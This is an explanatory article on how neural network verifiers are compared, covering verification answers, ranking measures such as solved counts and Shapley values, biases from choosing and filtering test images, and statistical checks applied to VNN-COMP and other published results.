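# How neural network verifiers are compared and how the results are reported

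## What does a comparison of neural network verifiers measure?

A neural network verifier is a program that tries to prove that a neural network behaves as specified for every input in a given region, or to find an input for which it does not. Testing cannot prove this because it covers only the inputs someone tried. It can miss adversarial examples, which are inputs altered in ways that make the network fail, such as an image that the network mislabels after a change too small for a person to notice. These failures matter because engineers now build neural networks into systems that steer cars and advise pilots.

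There are many neural network verifiers, and they differ greatly in speed and in the kinds of network they accept. Papers and an annual competition rank them, usually by one or two numbers per verifier. To interpret a ranking, readers need to know what counts as an answer and how the numbers are calculated from the answers.

### The problem and its possible answers

A verification problem consists of a network $N$, a condition $\phi$ that describes the allowed inputs, and a condition $\psi$ that describes the acceptable outputs. Brix, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)*, write the property to be proved as

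$$\forall x:\; x \models \phi \;\Rightarrow\; N(x) \models \psi ,$$

which means that every allowed input leads to an acceptable output. Verifiers usually work on the negation:

$$\exists x:\; x \models \phi \,\wedge\, N(x) \models \neg\psi .$$

An $x$ that satisfies this second formula is a counterexample. The standard answers refer to this formula. *Sat*, for satisfiable, means that a counterexample exists and the property fails, and *unsat* means that none exists and the property holds. Unsat is therefore the result the network's owner wants, though newcomers tend to read the two the wrong way round.

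The property that most comparisons use is local robustness of an image classifier. Take a network that reads handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of small grey images with 784 pixels each, and take an image $x$ of a seven that the network labels correctly. The network gives each digit a score, and its label is the digit with the highest score. Robustness at $x$ requires

$$\arg\max_i N(x')_i = 7 \quad \text{for all } x' \text{ with } \lVert x - x' \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon .$$

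The expression on the right limits the change in any single pixel to the perturbation radius $\varepsilon$. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.012, each pixel can independently become lighter or darker by up to about three of the 255 brightness steps. The allowed inputs then form a box with $2^{784}$ corners, far too many to try one by one. Other properties don't involve images. The ACAS Xu networks advise aircraft on how to avoid a collision, and one property requires that, when an intruder is straight ahead and closing in, neither a strong left nor a strong right turn comes out as the worst option.

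An instance is one network paired with one property (competitions add a time limit), and a benchmark is a set of related instances. Verifiers leave many instances undecided. Instead of returning sat or unsat, the verifier answers "unknown", runs out of time or memory, or stops with an error.

A verifier is *sound* if it never reports a false property as proved, so a program that answers "unknown" to everything is sound. A *complete* verifier would decide every instance if it had enough time and memory. Programs that only search for adversarial examples are incomplete because they can establish sat, but failing to find an example doesn't prove that none exists. Definitions vary slightly. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) also requires a sound verifier to produce only genuine counterexamples, whereas the survey *Algorithms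 for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) counts false counterexamples as a form of incompleteness. Every comparison limits time and memory, so complete verifiers also leave some instances undecided.

Most leading verifiers combine bound propagation with branch and bound, a method that *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes in detail. The verifier first expresses the property as a quantity that must stay positive, such as the score for seven minus the best rival score. It then pushes the range of possible inputs through the network layer by layer to get a lower bound on that quantity. A positive bound proves the property, so the answer is unsat. A negative bound may be a false alarm, because the calculation uses straight-line approximations for "unstable" neurons, whose input can be positive or negative within that range. If the suspected counterexample is not real, the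 verifier picks an unstable neuron and splits the problem into two cases, one where the neuron's input is positive and one where it is negative. Neither case needs an approximation for that neuron, so the bounds usually tighten. In a small example from *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the whole problem has a bound of −2.7 and its two halves have bounds of −2.52 and −2.65, all false alarms. One level further down, the verifier proves two parts, with bounds of 0.23 and 0.24, leaves one open at −0.75, and finds a real counterexample in another, with a bound of −2, so the answer is sat. With $k$ unstable neurons there can be up to $2^k$ parts, which is why one instance can take a fraction of a second and a similar-looking one can take days.

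### From answers to numbers

The simplest measure is the **solved count**, the number of instances on which a verifier gives a correct sat or unsat answer within the limits. Every instance counts equally, so one that every verifier solves in a second adds as much as one that only a single verifier can solve.

**Mean running time** depends on what time is assigned to undecided instances, which have no finishing time. *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification* (König, Bosman and colleagues, 2024), an independent study of eight verifiers, uses the full time limit of 3,600 seconds. (The measure PAR-2 uses twice the limit.) Its tables therefore list a mean of 3,600 seconds for the verifier MN-BaB on networks with the tanh activation function, although the program had returned an error on them. The means also include only instances that at least one verifier in the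 comparison solved. Adding a verifier that solves instances no other verifier solved therefore raises the mean time of the others.

**Certified accuracy** is the share of test inputs that a network classifies correctly and that a verifier proves robust at a stated radius. It comes from research on training robust networks, where it is the primary metric, according to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026). *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) treats it as a lower bound on the true share of correct and robust inputs, and the size of the gap depends on the verifier. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports a network for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, that labels 83.54% of the test images correctly and has a certified accuracy of 66.04% at a radius of 2/255. The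 verifier ran out of time on 658 of the 10,000 images. If all of those are robust, the true share is 72.62%.

Certified accuracy depends on both the network and the verifier. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) makes the same point about verifiers with loose bounds, which undercount robust inputs. Certified accuracy can be used to compare either networks or verifiers, as long as the other is held fixed. If both change between two rows of a table, readers can't tell which one caused the difference in certified accuracy.

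Two further measures describe what a verifier adds to a group. Imagine a user who runs several verifiers side by side and takes the first answer that arrives. Let $s(V)$ be the number of instances that at least one verifier in the set $V$ solves. The **marginal contribution** of a verifier $v$ is the loss from removing it,

$$MC_v(V) = s(V) - s(V \setminus \{v\}),$$

or, put differently, the number of instances that only $v$ can solve. The **Shapley value** comes from game theory, where it serves to divide a joint profit fairly among partners. Fréchette, Kotthoff and colleagues (2016), in *Using the Shapley Value to Analyze Algorithm Portfolios*, proposed it for comparing solvers. Let the $n$ verifiers join the group one at a time, note how many new instances $v$ brings when it joins, and average over all $n!$ possible orders:

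$$\varphi_v(V) = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\pi} \bigl( s(V_v^{\pi}) - s(V_v^{\pi} \setminus \{v\}) \bigr),$$

where $V_v^{\pi}$ contains $v$ and everyone who joined before it in the order $\pi$.

### A toy case with three verifiers

Suppose a benchmark has eight instances. Verifier A solves instances 1 to 6, B solves 1 to 5, and C solves 7 and 8, so the solved counts are 6, 5 and 2. Removing A from the group leaves only instance 6 unsolved, removing B leaves none unsolved, and removing C leaves two, so the marginal contributions are 1, 0 and 2. To compute the Shapley values, we go through the six orders in which the verifiers can join the group.

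| Joining order | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| A, C, B | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| B, A, C | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| B, C, A | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| C, A, B | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| C, B, A | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Mean (Shapley value) | 3.5 | 2.5 | 2 |

A shortcut is to split the credit for each instance equally among the verifiers that solve it. A and B each get half a point for each of instances 1 to 5, and the full point for each remaining instance goes to the one verifier that solves it. The values add up to 8, the number of instances that the group solves.

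The verifiers rank A, B, C by solved count and C, A, B by marginal contribution. The Shapley value also gives the order A, B, C, but B's lead over C is half an instance, compared with three instances by solved count. All three rankings are valid. Someone who can install only one program should choose A, and someone who already has A should add C and does not need B.

If a fourth verifier is added that is an exact copy of A, it ties for first place on solved count, and A's marginal contribution drops to zero because the copy solves everything A solves. Fréchette and colleagues raise both effects as objections to the older measures. The Shapley value is less affected, but it still changes. A and its copy now get about 2.17 each, C keeps 2, and B falls to 1.67, so C overtakes B although neither program has changed. A verifier's measured contribution to a group always depends on which other verifiers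 were chosen for the comparison.

Real results show the same pattern. The table gives König and colleagues' results for five verifiers that run on CPUs, tested on 2,500 MNIST instances whose networks use ReLU, the most common activation function. The last two columns give each verifier's share of the total.

| Verifier | Solved | Mean time (s) | Share of marginal contributions | Share of Shapley values |
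|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriNet | 1,799 | 263 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| nnenum | 1,754 | 389 | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| Marabou | 1,001 | 1,801 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Neurify | 871 | 1,964 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| BaBSB | 358 | 3,241 | 0.22 | 0.06 |

Solved count, mean time and Shapley value all rank the verifiers in the same order here. Marginal contribution nearly reverses that order, with VeriNet last and Neurify first. König and colleagues conclude that each method solved a sizeable fraction of instances that no other method could. That seems too strong for this table. The five verifiers together solved 1,913 instances, and VeriNet missed only 114 of them, so any instance that only one of the other four solved must be among those 114. Neurify's leading share of 0.25 therefore represents at most about 35 instances, which the share alone does not show.

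### Where the evidence comes from

Most of the evidence on how verifiers compare comes from two sources. One is VNN-COMP, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, which has taken place every year since 2020, though its website traces the series to a workshop in 2019. In the first edition, the teams ran their own programs on their own machines, which had between 4 and 40 processors, and Brix and colleagues call the results incomparable for that reason. Since 2021, the organisers have run all the tools themselves on rented cloud machines of roughly equal cost, with networks and properties in shared file formats. Each tool's developers still adapt it to the benchmarks and supply its parameters.

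The 2026 edition of VNN-COMP had 13 tools. Its regular track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances, ranging from image classifiers and aircraft advice to power grids and the screening of chatbot questions. Ladner and colleagues count 3,164 solved instances for the winner, α,β-CROWN, and 3,108 for the runner-up, Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding tool. PyRAT followed with 2,679, and the last-placed tool solved 254. The official ranking is based on points, not these counts. Both the points and the counts show what a verifier can do when the people who know it best have prepared it for the kind of problem used in the competition.

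König, Bosman, Hoos and van Rijn set out to measure how verifiers perform for a user who runs them with their default settings. They tested eight complete verifiers, five that run on CPUs and three that run on GPUs. They collected 79 image classifiers from earlier papers, 41 for MNIST and 38 for CIFAR-10, and drew 100 images for each, giving 7,900 instances at their main radius of 0.012. They repeated the runs at eight other radii. Each query had a time limit of 3,600 seconds. Each CPU verifier ran on one core with 3 gigabytes of memory, and each GPU verifier ran on one GTX 1080 Ti graphics card. Each verifier was run only on the types of network its developers say it supports. The study used about 16 years of CPU time and one year of GPU time.

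The study covers only the robustness of image classifiers, and its verifiers date from 2022 or earlier, so it doesn't show which verifier is best today. VNN-COMP has the current tools and a far wider range of problems. The study's CPU verifiers also ran through a common interface whose copy of VeriNet lagged behind the standalone program. The study is still useful because it tests many networks without tuning the verifiers and reports results for each instance, so a reader can recompute the ranking under a different measure.

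### One row of a results table

Most readers meet all this in the form of a table in a paper. Here is an imagined row.

| Verifier | Network | ε | Unsat | Sat | Undecided | Mean time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | CIFAR-10, convolutional | 2/255 | 62 | 17 | 21 | 71.4 |

The results in this row depend on which hundred images and which radius were chosen, on the time limit, which the row omits, and on how the 21 undecided instances count toward the mean of 71.4 seconds. They also depend on the machine, including whether it had a graphics card, and on V's settings, which may be the defaults or may come from its developers or the people who ran the comparison. Somebody may have checked that the 17 counterexamples are real, and the network may have gone through a file converter before V loaded it.

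## Which test inputs are verified, and why so often the first hundred images?

The MNIST and CIFAR-10 test sets hold 10,000 images each, and papers that compare verifiers rarely use all of them. Many use the first 100, 200 or 1,000 images in the test file. The main reasons are to save computing time and to keep the results comparable with those in older papers.

### Cost and inherited image sets

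The computing time required is easiest to see with verifiers based on semidefinite programming (SDP), a form of optimisation that can give tighter bounds than straight-line approximations but takes far longer. Wang and colleagues compared their verifier β-CROWN with one of these, SDP-FO, which needs two to three hours on a GPU to check a single property. A classifier with ten labels has nine incorrect labels to rule out for each image, so 200 images make 1,800 properties. At three hours each, they would take 5,400 GPU hours, the figure Wang and colleagues give. The full test set would take 270,000 hours, or about 31 years on one GPU.

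They therefore copied SDP-FO's results from its own paper and ran β-CROWN and a third verifier, PRIMA, on the same 200 images, the first 200 of the CIFAR-10 test set. Copied results are comparable with new ones only if the images match, so the faster methods were also limited to the images the slowest one had time for. For another table, they reused 1,000 images and the perturbation radii from three earlier papers.

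Shared software makes it easy to reuse the same test images. The tool ERAN includes DeepPoly, an influential verifier from ETH Zurich, as well as DeepZ, RefineZono and kPoly, according to *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021). A researcher who adds a method to such a tool can rerun the older methods on the same images with little effort, and has little reason to pick new images.

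Samples of 100 images are common even in papers that don't take the first images in the file. König and colleagues sample 100 images per network and set a one-hour limit per image, so each verifier takes at most 100 hours per network. A full test set of 10,000 images could take 10,000 hours, which is more than a year.

The first hundred test images are a convenient sample because readers can tell exactly which images to load without a seed, list or script. Every verifier is also tested on the same images, so none can come out ahead because it happened to get easier ones.

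### The order of the test file

A test file need not be in random order. If it were sorted by label, the first hundred images might all show the digit zero. MNIST has a milder version of this problem. LeCun, Cortes and Burges write in *THE MNIST DATABASE* that, of the 10,000 test images, "The first 5000 are cleaner and easier than the last 5000." US Census Bureau employees wrote 5,000 of the test digits and high-school students wrote the other 5,000, and the employees' digits are much easier to recognise.

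The order may be the other way round. LeCun and colleagues describe the students' digits first and say they then completed the test set with the employees' digits, which suggests that the students' digits come first. *Cold Case* (2019) traces each MNIST digit back to its writer, so anyone can check the order. A quicker test is to compare a classifier's error rates on the two halves.

Either way, the first hundred images come from only one of the two groups. So do the first 200 and the first 1,000, so using that many instead doesn't fix the problem. A random draw of 100 would contain about 50 from each group. Each writer's digits also appear together in the employees' collection, so consecutive images from it may come from just a few people.

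This could affect a ranking as well as the percentages. A network usually separates a clean digit from its rivals by a wider margin, so clean digits should give more proofs and fewer counterexamples, and verifiers differ in which of the two they are good at. König and colleagues report an extreme case. Of the MNIST instances that their CPU verifiers solved on ReLU networks, 1,744 were unsat (proofs) and only 169 were sat (counterexamples). On the matching CIFAR-10 instances, 26 were unsat and 946 were sat. From MNIST to CIFAR-10, nnenum fell from second place to last, with 76 solved, while Neurify rose from fourth to first, with 915. The networks changed along with the images, so the mix of answers can't be the whole explanation, and the two halves of MNIST surely differ much less than MNIST and CIFAR-10 do. Running the same verifiers on a hundred images from each half would be an easy way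 to check whether the ranking changes.

### Repeated use

A fixed set of images also becomes less informative as developers keep tuning on it. Suppose a developer tries ten rules for choosing which neuron to split and keeps the one that solves the most of the usual hundred images. Part of that rule's lead is luck with those images, so the lead will shrink on others. The next developer starts from the winning rule and repeats the process. The proofs remain valid, since tuning on particular images doesn't make a sound verifier unsound, but the solved count is no longer a fair estimate of how the verifier does on other images.

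Tuning a verifier to fixed test instances is hard to tell apart from real progress. The ACAS Xu benchmark has used the same ten properties since 2017. The original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. Ladner and colleagues report that in 2026, three tools solved all 186 instances with a limit of 116 seconds per instance. Better algorithms and hardware must explain much of that improvement, but we can't tell how much from a benchmark whose instances never change.

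New images can help show whether a verifier has been fitted to the usual test images. *Cold Case* reconstructs 50,000 MNIST test digits that had never been distributed, to find out how 25 years of experiments on one test set have affected the reported results. It studies classifiers, but the same digits would work for verifiers. If a verifier leads on the first hundred images but not on a few hundred of the new ones, its developers probably fitted it to the old set.

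### Filters and denominators

After choosing the images, authors often remove some. There are three common filters:

- **Misclassified images.** The network already gets the unchanged image wrong, so the robustness property fails and there is nothing to verify.
- **Images that an attack breaks.** The usual attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which changes the image in small steps towards a wrong label while staying within the allowed radius. If it succeeds, the answer is sat.
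- **Images that a simple method proves.** A fast bound calculation without any branching already shows that the answer is unsat.

Each filter makes the denominator smaller. Suppose there are 100 images and the network mislabels 8. An attack succeeds on 22 of the other 92, and a simple method verifies 50 of the remaining 70, leaving 50 easy images and 20 hard ones. Verifier P verifies all 50 easy images and 8 hard ones. Verifier Q works differently and verifies 44 easy images and 12 hard ones.

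| Images kept | Number | Proved by P | Proved by Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 58 (58%) | 56 (56%) |
| Correctly classified | 92 | 58 (63%) | 56 (61%) |
| Also unbroken by the attack | 70 | 58 (83%) | 56 (80%) |
| Also unproved by the simple method | 20 | 8 (40%) | 12 (60%) |

The first two filters raise both percentages but can't change which is higher, because no sound verifier could have proved the images they remove, whereas the third filter reverses the order.

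Wang and colleagues did not run the verifiers on images that the network misclassified or on which a PGD attack succeeded. Skipping these images saves time and leaves certified accuracy unchanged, as long as they are still counted in the denominator.

When a comparison counts sat answers as well as proofs, the attack filter can change the order too. The CIFAR-100 benchmark of VNN-COMP shows how. It has two networks that sort small photographs into 100 classes, with 100 random test images for each. The proposers removed images that CROWN, a fast bound propagation method, could prove, but kept some with known counterexamples, about 18% of the total, to catch tools that wrongly report a proof. These are some of the 2026 results that Ladner and colleagues list for the 200 instances:

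| Tool | Unsat | Sat | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 127 | 33 | 160 |
| Vibecheck | 125 | 33 | 158 |
| Bright | 89 | 33 | 122 |
| PyRAT | 88 | 31 | 119 |
| NNV | 93 | 12 | 105 |
| SuperSimple | 0 | 33 | 33 |

NNV solved fewer instances than Bright and PyRAT but proved more. If the proposers had also removed every image with a counterexample, NNV would have finished ahead of both, and SuperSimple, a deliberately basic pipeline, would have scored zero.

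The ViT benchmark uses the attack filter. It consists of two small vision transformers, which are image classifiers built on the same architecture as language models, with CIFAR-10 images as inputs and a radius of 1/255. The proposers dropped every image that PGD could break in 1,000 restarts of 100 steps and those that a CROWN-like method could easily verify, then chose 100 of the remaining images at random for each network. In 2026, no tool found a counterexample on this benchmark.

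Because the images are filtered, the percentages don't measure the networks' certified accuracy. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 instances, or 61.5%, but the two networks label only 59.78% and 62.21% of the test images correctly before any verification. The benchmark's description doesn't give the number of images that each filter removed, so readers can't convert the 61.5% into certified accuracy.

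The filter also makes false proofs harder to detect, because it removed the instances with known counterexamples, which are the easiest way to expose them. The benchmark's proposers warn that it may fail to reveal unsound tools. The tool ACT reported all 200 instances as proved, 77 more than the runner-up. These proofs may all be right, but ACT proved only 35 instances on CIFAR-100, and the organisers marked ten of its answers on other benchmarks as incorrect.

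### Does a filter favour the tool it comes from?

The team behind α,β-CROWN proposed both benchmarks and filtered them with CROWN, the method its own tool builds on. This puts the tool at a disadvantage when verifiers are compared by the number of instances they solve. The filter removed instances that α,β-CROWN was certain to solve, but kept images that CROWN can't prove and some other quick method can, so a rival built on such a method still gets credit for images it finds easy. Verifier Q in the example above also gains from the filter, because it was weak on the images that the filter removed.

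There are also arguments for the opposite view. The remaining instances are those where CROWN's bounds are too loose, and α,β-CROWN's developers have spent years tightening those bounds. The CIFAR-100 networks were trained with CROWN, which probably makes them better suited to verifiers of that family. Filtering out the instances on which the top tools agree also makes the differences between those tools look larger.

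The results don't show what effect the filtering had. α,β-CROWN beat Vibecheck by two instances on CIFAR-100 and lost to it by one on TinyImageNet, which was filtered in a similar way. Measuring the effect would require running the same tools on both the unfiltered and filtered sets of images.

A benchmark introduced in 2026 goes further and selects instances by the running time of one tool. Its proposer ran α,β-CROWN in its standard configuration on the full test sets of six networks, a total of 60,000 instances, with a limit of 1,000 seconds. For each network he drew two instances that took up to 10 seconds, two that took 10 to 100 seconds, three that took 100 to 1,000 seconds, and three on which the tool ran out of time. α,β-CROWN had therefore failed on 18 of the benchmark's 60 instances, or 30%, compared with 5% of the original 60,000. This selection works against α,β-CROWN, because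 a tool with different strengths might solve some of those 18. α,β-CROWN still came first, solving 38 instances to Vibecheck's 33 and NeuralSAT's 20, so its lead is more convincing than the same margin on a neutral sample would be.

### Random samples, fresh instances and full test sets

The simplest replacement for the first hundred images is a random hundred drawn with a published seed, the number that starts a random generator. Anyone with the script and the seed gets the same images, and the order of the file no longer matters. Several VNN-COMP benchmarks work this way. One of them, on predicting how long aircraft parts will last, includes a script that generates new properties around other test inputs when the user changes the seed. But researchers can try several seeds and report the one that makes their tool look best, unless somebody else picks the seed or they commit to it beforehand.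 And if later papers keep reusing the seed, its hundred images become less useful as a test, just as the first hundred do.

VNN-COMP deals with both by generating instances late. In 2021 the organisers encouraged benchmark proposers to supply a script that creates new random instances for the final evaluation, and in 2022 they made randomisation compulsory, according to Brix and colleagues. Teams could tune their tools on an initial set but had no access to the final test instances. In 2025 teams still had to choose their parameters before the final test sets became public, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

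Fresh instances stop a team from fitting its tool to particular images, but the team can still fit it to the networks, which stay the same. Some benchmarks can't be refreshed at all, most obviously ACAS Xu, which has a fixed list of properties. For CIFAR-100, any new instances have to come from images that have already been through the CROWN filter, which the proposers ran in advance on a machine with a GPU because the networks are so large.

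Verifying the full test set removes the need to choose images, so the sampling seed and file order no longer matter. The run on 60,000 instances shows that this is now feasible for some networks, but it takes a lot of computing time. The 2,994 instances that timed out in that run used about 830 hours, or nearly 35 days.

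## How much can a result on a hundred images tell?

Suppose verifier A solves 64 of 100 instances and verifier B solves 60. As long as the answers are correct, these counts have no sampling error as a description of those 100 instances. The claim that A is better than B on problems of this kind also covers instances that nobody ran, so it can be false even if every number in the results table is right.

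Sometimes a reader only needs to know about the instances that were tested. ACAS Xu has 186 fixed instances, and someone who wants exactly those properties settled can go by the solved counts. Test images are different, because hardly anyone needs a proof about one particular photograph. The hundred images stand in for all the others the network might receive.

### The margin of error for one verifier

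Suppose a verifier proves 60 of 100 randomly drawn images, which gives a certified accuracy of 60%. Another random hundred might have given 55% or 66%. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express this uncertainty. For a share $\hat p$ observed on $n$ images, its two ends are

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}},$$

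where $z = 1.96$ gives a 95% interval, meaning that about 95% of intervals calculated this way contain the true share. With $\hat p = 0.6$ and $n = 100$, the numerator is 0.619 ± 0.098 and the denominator is 1.038, so the interval runs from 50% to 69%. With 6,000 proofs on 10,000 images it runs from 59% to 61%. A hundred times as many images make the interval only about ten times narrower.

The simpler textbook formula, $\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, gives almost the same result here but fails when a verifier solves every instance. In 2026, α,β-CROWN solved all 18 instances of a VNN-COMP benchmark built on the image classifier VGGNet16. For this result, the textbook interval has zero width at 100%, whereas the Wilson interval runs from 82% to 100%.

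Both formulas assume that the images were drawn at random, but the first hundred MNIST images were not. The formulas also leave out undecided instances, which can add more uncertainty than sampling error when the test set is large. For the CIFAR-10 network with a certified accuracy of 66.04% on 10,000 images, the Wilson interval is about two percentage points wide, while the 658 timeouts leave the results for 6.58% of the images undecided.

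### Two verifiers on the same images

For A's 64 solved instances, the Wilson interval is 54% to 73%, which overlaps heavily with B's 50% to 69%. This overlap doesn't show that the difference is noise, because the two intervals treat the results as if they came from separate samples. Both verifiers ran on the same images, and an easy image is usually easy for both, so a sample with more easy images than usual raises both counts.

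Images that both verifiers solve, or that neither solves, don't help to decide which is better. The information is in the *discordant* instances, which exactly one of the two solves. McNemar's exact test uses only these. If the verifiers were equally good, each discordant instance would be like a coin toss. Let $b$ be the number that only A solves and $c$ the smaller number that only B solves. The probability of a split at least this lopsided, in either direction, is

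$$p = 2\sum_{k=b}^{b+c} \binom{b+c}{k}\left(\tfrac12\right)^{b+c}.$$

The first two rows of this table both have solved counts of 64 and 60. The third row has the same proportions as the second, but on ten times as many images.

| Images | Both solve | Only A | Only B | Neither | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 4 | 0 | 36 | 0.125 |
| 100 | 52 | 12 | 8 | 28 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 520 | 120 | 80 | 280 | 0.006 |

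In the first row, four coins all landed the same way, which happens in 2 of 16 possible outcomes. In the second, a split of 12 to 8 or more uneven happens about half the time. If a paper prints only the totals, readers can't tell these two rows apart.

If five instances are discordant and all favour A, p = 0.0625, so a comparison needs at least six discordant instances to reach the customary 0.05. The totals alone are therefore enough to judge some results. On the 2026 benchmark of 60 instances that its proposer chose by α,β-CROWN's running time, α,β-CROWN solved 38 and Vibecheck 33. The lowest p possible with a lead of five is 0.0625, and only if α,β-CROWN solved everything Vibecheck did. On CIFAR-100, where the lead was 160 to 158, p can't be below 0.5. The tools may still differ on such problems, but these benchmarks are too small to show it.

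The number of images needed to detect a difference between two verifiers depends on how often they disagree. Suppose A's true lead over B is four percentage points and a researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting it at the 0.05 level. That takes about 200 images if B never solves anything that A misses, and about 1,000 if, on average, A alone solves 12 of every 100 images and B alone solves 8. Comparing many tools also makes false positives more likely. The 13 tools of VNN-COMP 2026 form 78 pairs, so even if all of them were equally good, up to four pairs would be expected to pass the 0.05 threshold by chance.

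These statistical points also apply outside verification. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), a guide to the statistics of testing language models, recommends reporting the differences between pairs of models, with standard errors, alongside each model's score.

More instances are sometimes easy to get. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, describe software that generates instances whose answer is known from the way the network was built. A researcher can use it to produce thousands of instances and get a narrow interval. But that interval applies to networks built this way and may not carry over to the trained classifiers people use.

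### Many images, few networks

König and colleagues' study looks much safer, with 2,500 MNIST instances for ReLU networks. VeriNet solved 45 more of them than nnenum. The five CPU verifiers solved 1,913 between them, so VeriNet and nnenum can differ on at most 273. Even if they differ on that many, McNemar's test gives a p-value below 0.01.

But the test assumes that the instances are independent, and these are grouped by network, with 100 images for each of 25 networks. VeriNet's entire lead could come from one network. König and colleagues report that nnenum ran out of memory on 746 instances. If most of those involve the largest networks, the lead depends on how many large networks the collection happens to include.

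The error counts suggest that a verifier can fail on all 100 images for a network. Neurify can't read images stored with three dimensions, and on MNIST it returned 1,000 errors other than timeouts and memory failures, which is the number it would return if it failed on every image for ten networks. On CIFAR-10, four of the five CPU verifiers each returned exactly 1,400 such errors, most likely from failing on every image for 14 networks. In that case, Neurify's first place on CIFAR-10 would be based on only 11 of the 25 networks.

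A standard formula from survey statistics shows how much grouping can cost. If $n$ instances come in groups of $m$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between two results in the same group, they carry about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent instances. With $m = 100$ and $\rho = 0.1$, the 2,500 instances are worth about 230. If every network succeeded or failed as a whole, $\rho$ would be 1 and they would be worth 25.

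*On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (Le and Cao, 2026) provides data for estimating $\rho$. Le and Cao trained ten small MNIST networks that differed only in their random seed and ran α,β-CROWN on the first 100 test images, with five minutes per image. The networks' ordinary accuracy was almost identical, with a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points, but the share of images proved robust at a radius of 0.007 averaged 54.3% with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. If the networks were equally robust, chance would produce a standard deviation of about 5 points at most. These figures imply a $\rho$ of about one third, at which 2,500 instances give as much information as about 75 independent ones.

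That estimate is for one verifier's solved count. A comparison depends on the difference between two verifiers' counts, which could vary less from network to network. The spread also depends on the data. On networks that detect frost in pictures of Mars, Le and Cao found standard deviations of only 4.9 to 11.8 points, depending on the radius.

They also checked whether the same networks do best on different images, by comparing each network's results on the first 50 images with its results on the next 50. The correlation was at least 0.966 for MNIST but fell to 0.311 for Mars at one radius. Fifty images can therefore be enough to rank networks that differ greatly, but far too few to rank similar ones. For MNIST, both sets of 50 come from the same end of the test file, so the check can't show whether the ranking would hold for images at the other end.

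The usual remedy for grouped data is to resample whole groups. Here, that means drawing 25 networks at random from the 25, allowing repeats, keeping all hundred images for each, and calculating VeriNet's lead over nnenum. After 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of these leads form an interval. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses the same method for questions that each come in several paraphrases, resampling whole questions. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing language models, cites work in which allowing for grouping more than tripled the standard errors.

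Resampling the networks tests whether VeriNet would also lead on other networks of this kind. For a claim about only these 25 networks, resampling images within each network is more appropriate and will probably give a narrower interval. Neither method makes the collection representative. Of the study's 41 MNIST networks, 33 come from the repository of a single toolkit, ERAN, and many are variants of the same few designs. Running the verifiers at all nine radii raises the number of ReLU instances to 22,500 per dataset but adds no networks.

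### Resampling a competition

The same method works for competition totals, with benchmarks in place of networks. In VNN-COMP 2026, a tool could earn up to 100 points on each of the 24 benchmarks in the regular track, however many instances the benchmark had. The simplest check is to leave out one benchmark at a time and add up the scores on the rest. Another is to draw 24 benchmarks at random, allowing repeats, and do this many times to see how much the lead varies. The table shows the results of both checks on the scores that Ladner and colleagues list for the top four tools.

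| Lead | Points | Smallest lead with one benchmark left out | Standard error from resampling | Benchmarks ahead / tied / behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN over Vibecheck | 65.4 | 26.5 | 45 | 9 / 13 / 2 |
| Vibecheck over PyRAT | 465.0 | 375.0 | 116 | 19 / 5 / 0 |
| PyRAT over NeuralSAT | 88.1 | −8.8 | 113 | 8 / 6 / 10 |

Vibecheck's lead over PyRAT is secure, since PyRAT didn't outscore it on any benchmark. α,β-CROWN's lead over Vibecheck is less certain, and Vibecheck would come out ahead in roughly one resample in twenty. α,β-CROWN stays ahead whichever benchmark is left out, but more than half of its lead comes from one traffic-sign benchmark, where it found 36 counterexamples and Vibecheck found 22. Another 11.1 points come from two VGGNet16 instances that Vibecheck failed to solve.

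Third place depends on a single benchmark, safeNLP, which is about screening chatbot questions. NeuralSAT outscored PyRAT on ten benchmarks and trailed on eight, but it got zero points on safeNLP because the organisers penalised 86 of its answers as incorrect. Without safeNLP, it would have finished third. Wrong answers are a real defect, so this is no reason to drop the benchmark, but third place reflects NeuralSAT's errors on one set of problems more than any general difference in strength.

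These standard errors are calculated as if the benchmarks were a random sample of possible benchmarks, but proposers and participants chose them, and some are related. For example, the Relusplitter benchmark takes some of its instances from ACAS Xu, which is also a separate benchmark. Related benchmarks tend to favour the same tools, so the true uncertainty is probably larger than the standard errors in the table.

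### Running the same comparison twice

A verifier can also give different results when it is run twice on the same instance. Many start by searching for a counterexample from random points, so one run may find one that the next misses. GPUs can add numbers in a different order each time, which changes the last digits of a bound. Other jobs on the machine can slow a run down. These differences won't make a sound verifier prove a false property, but they can turn a solved instance into a timeout.

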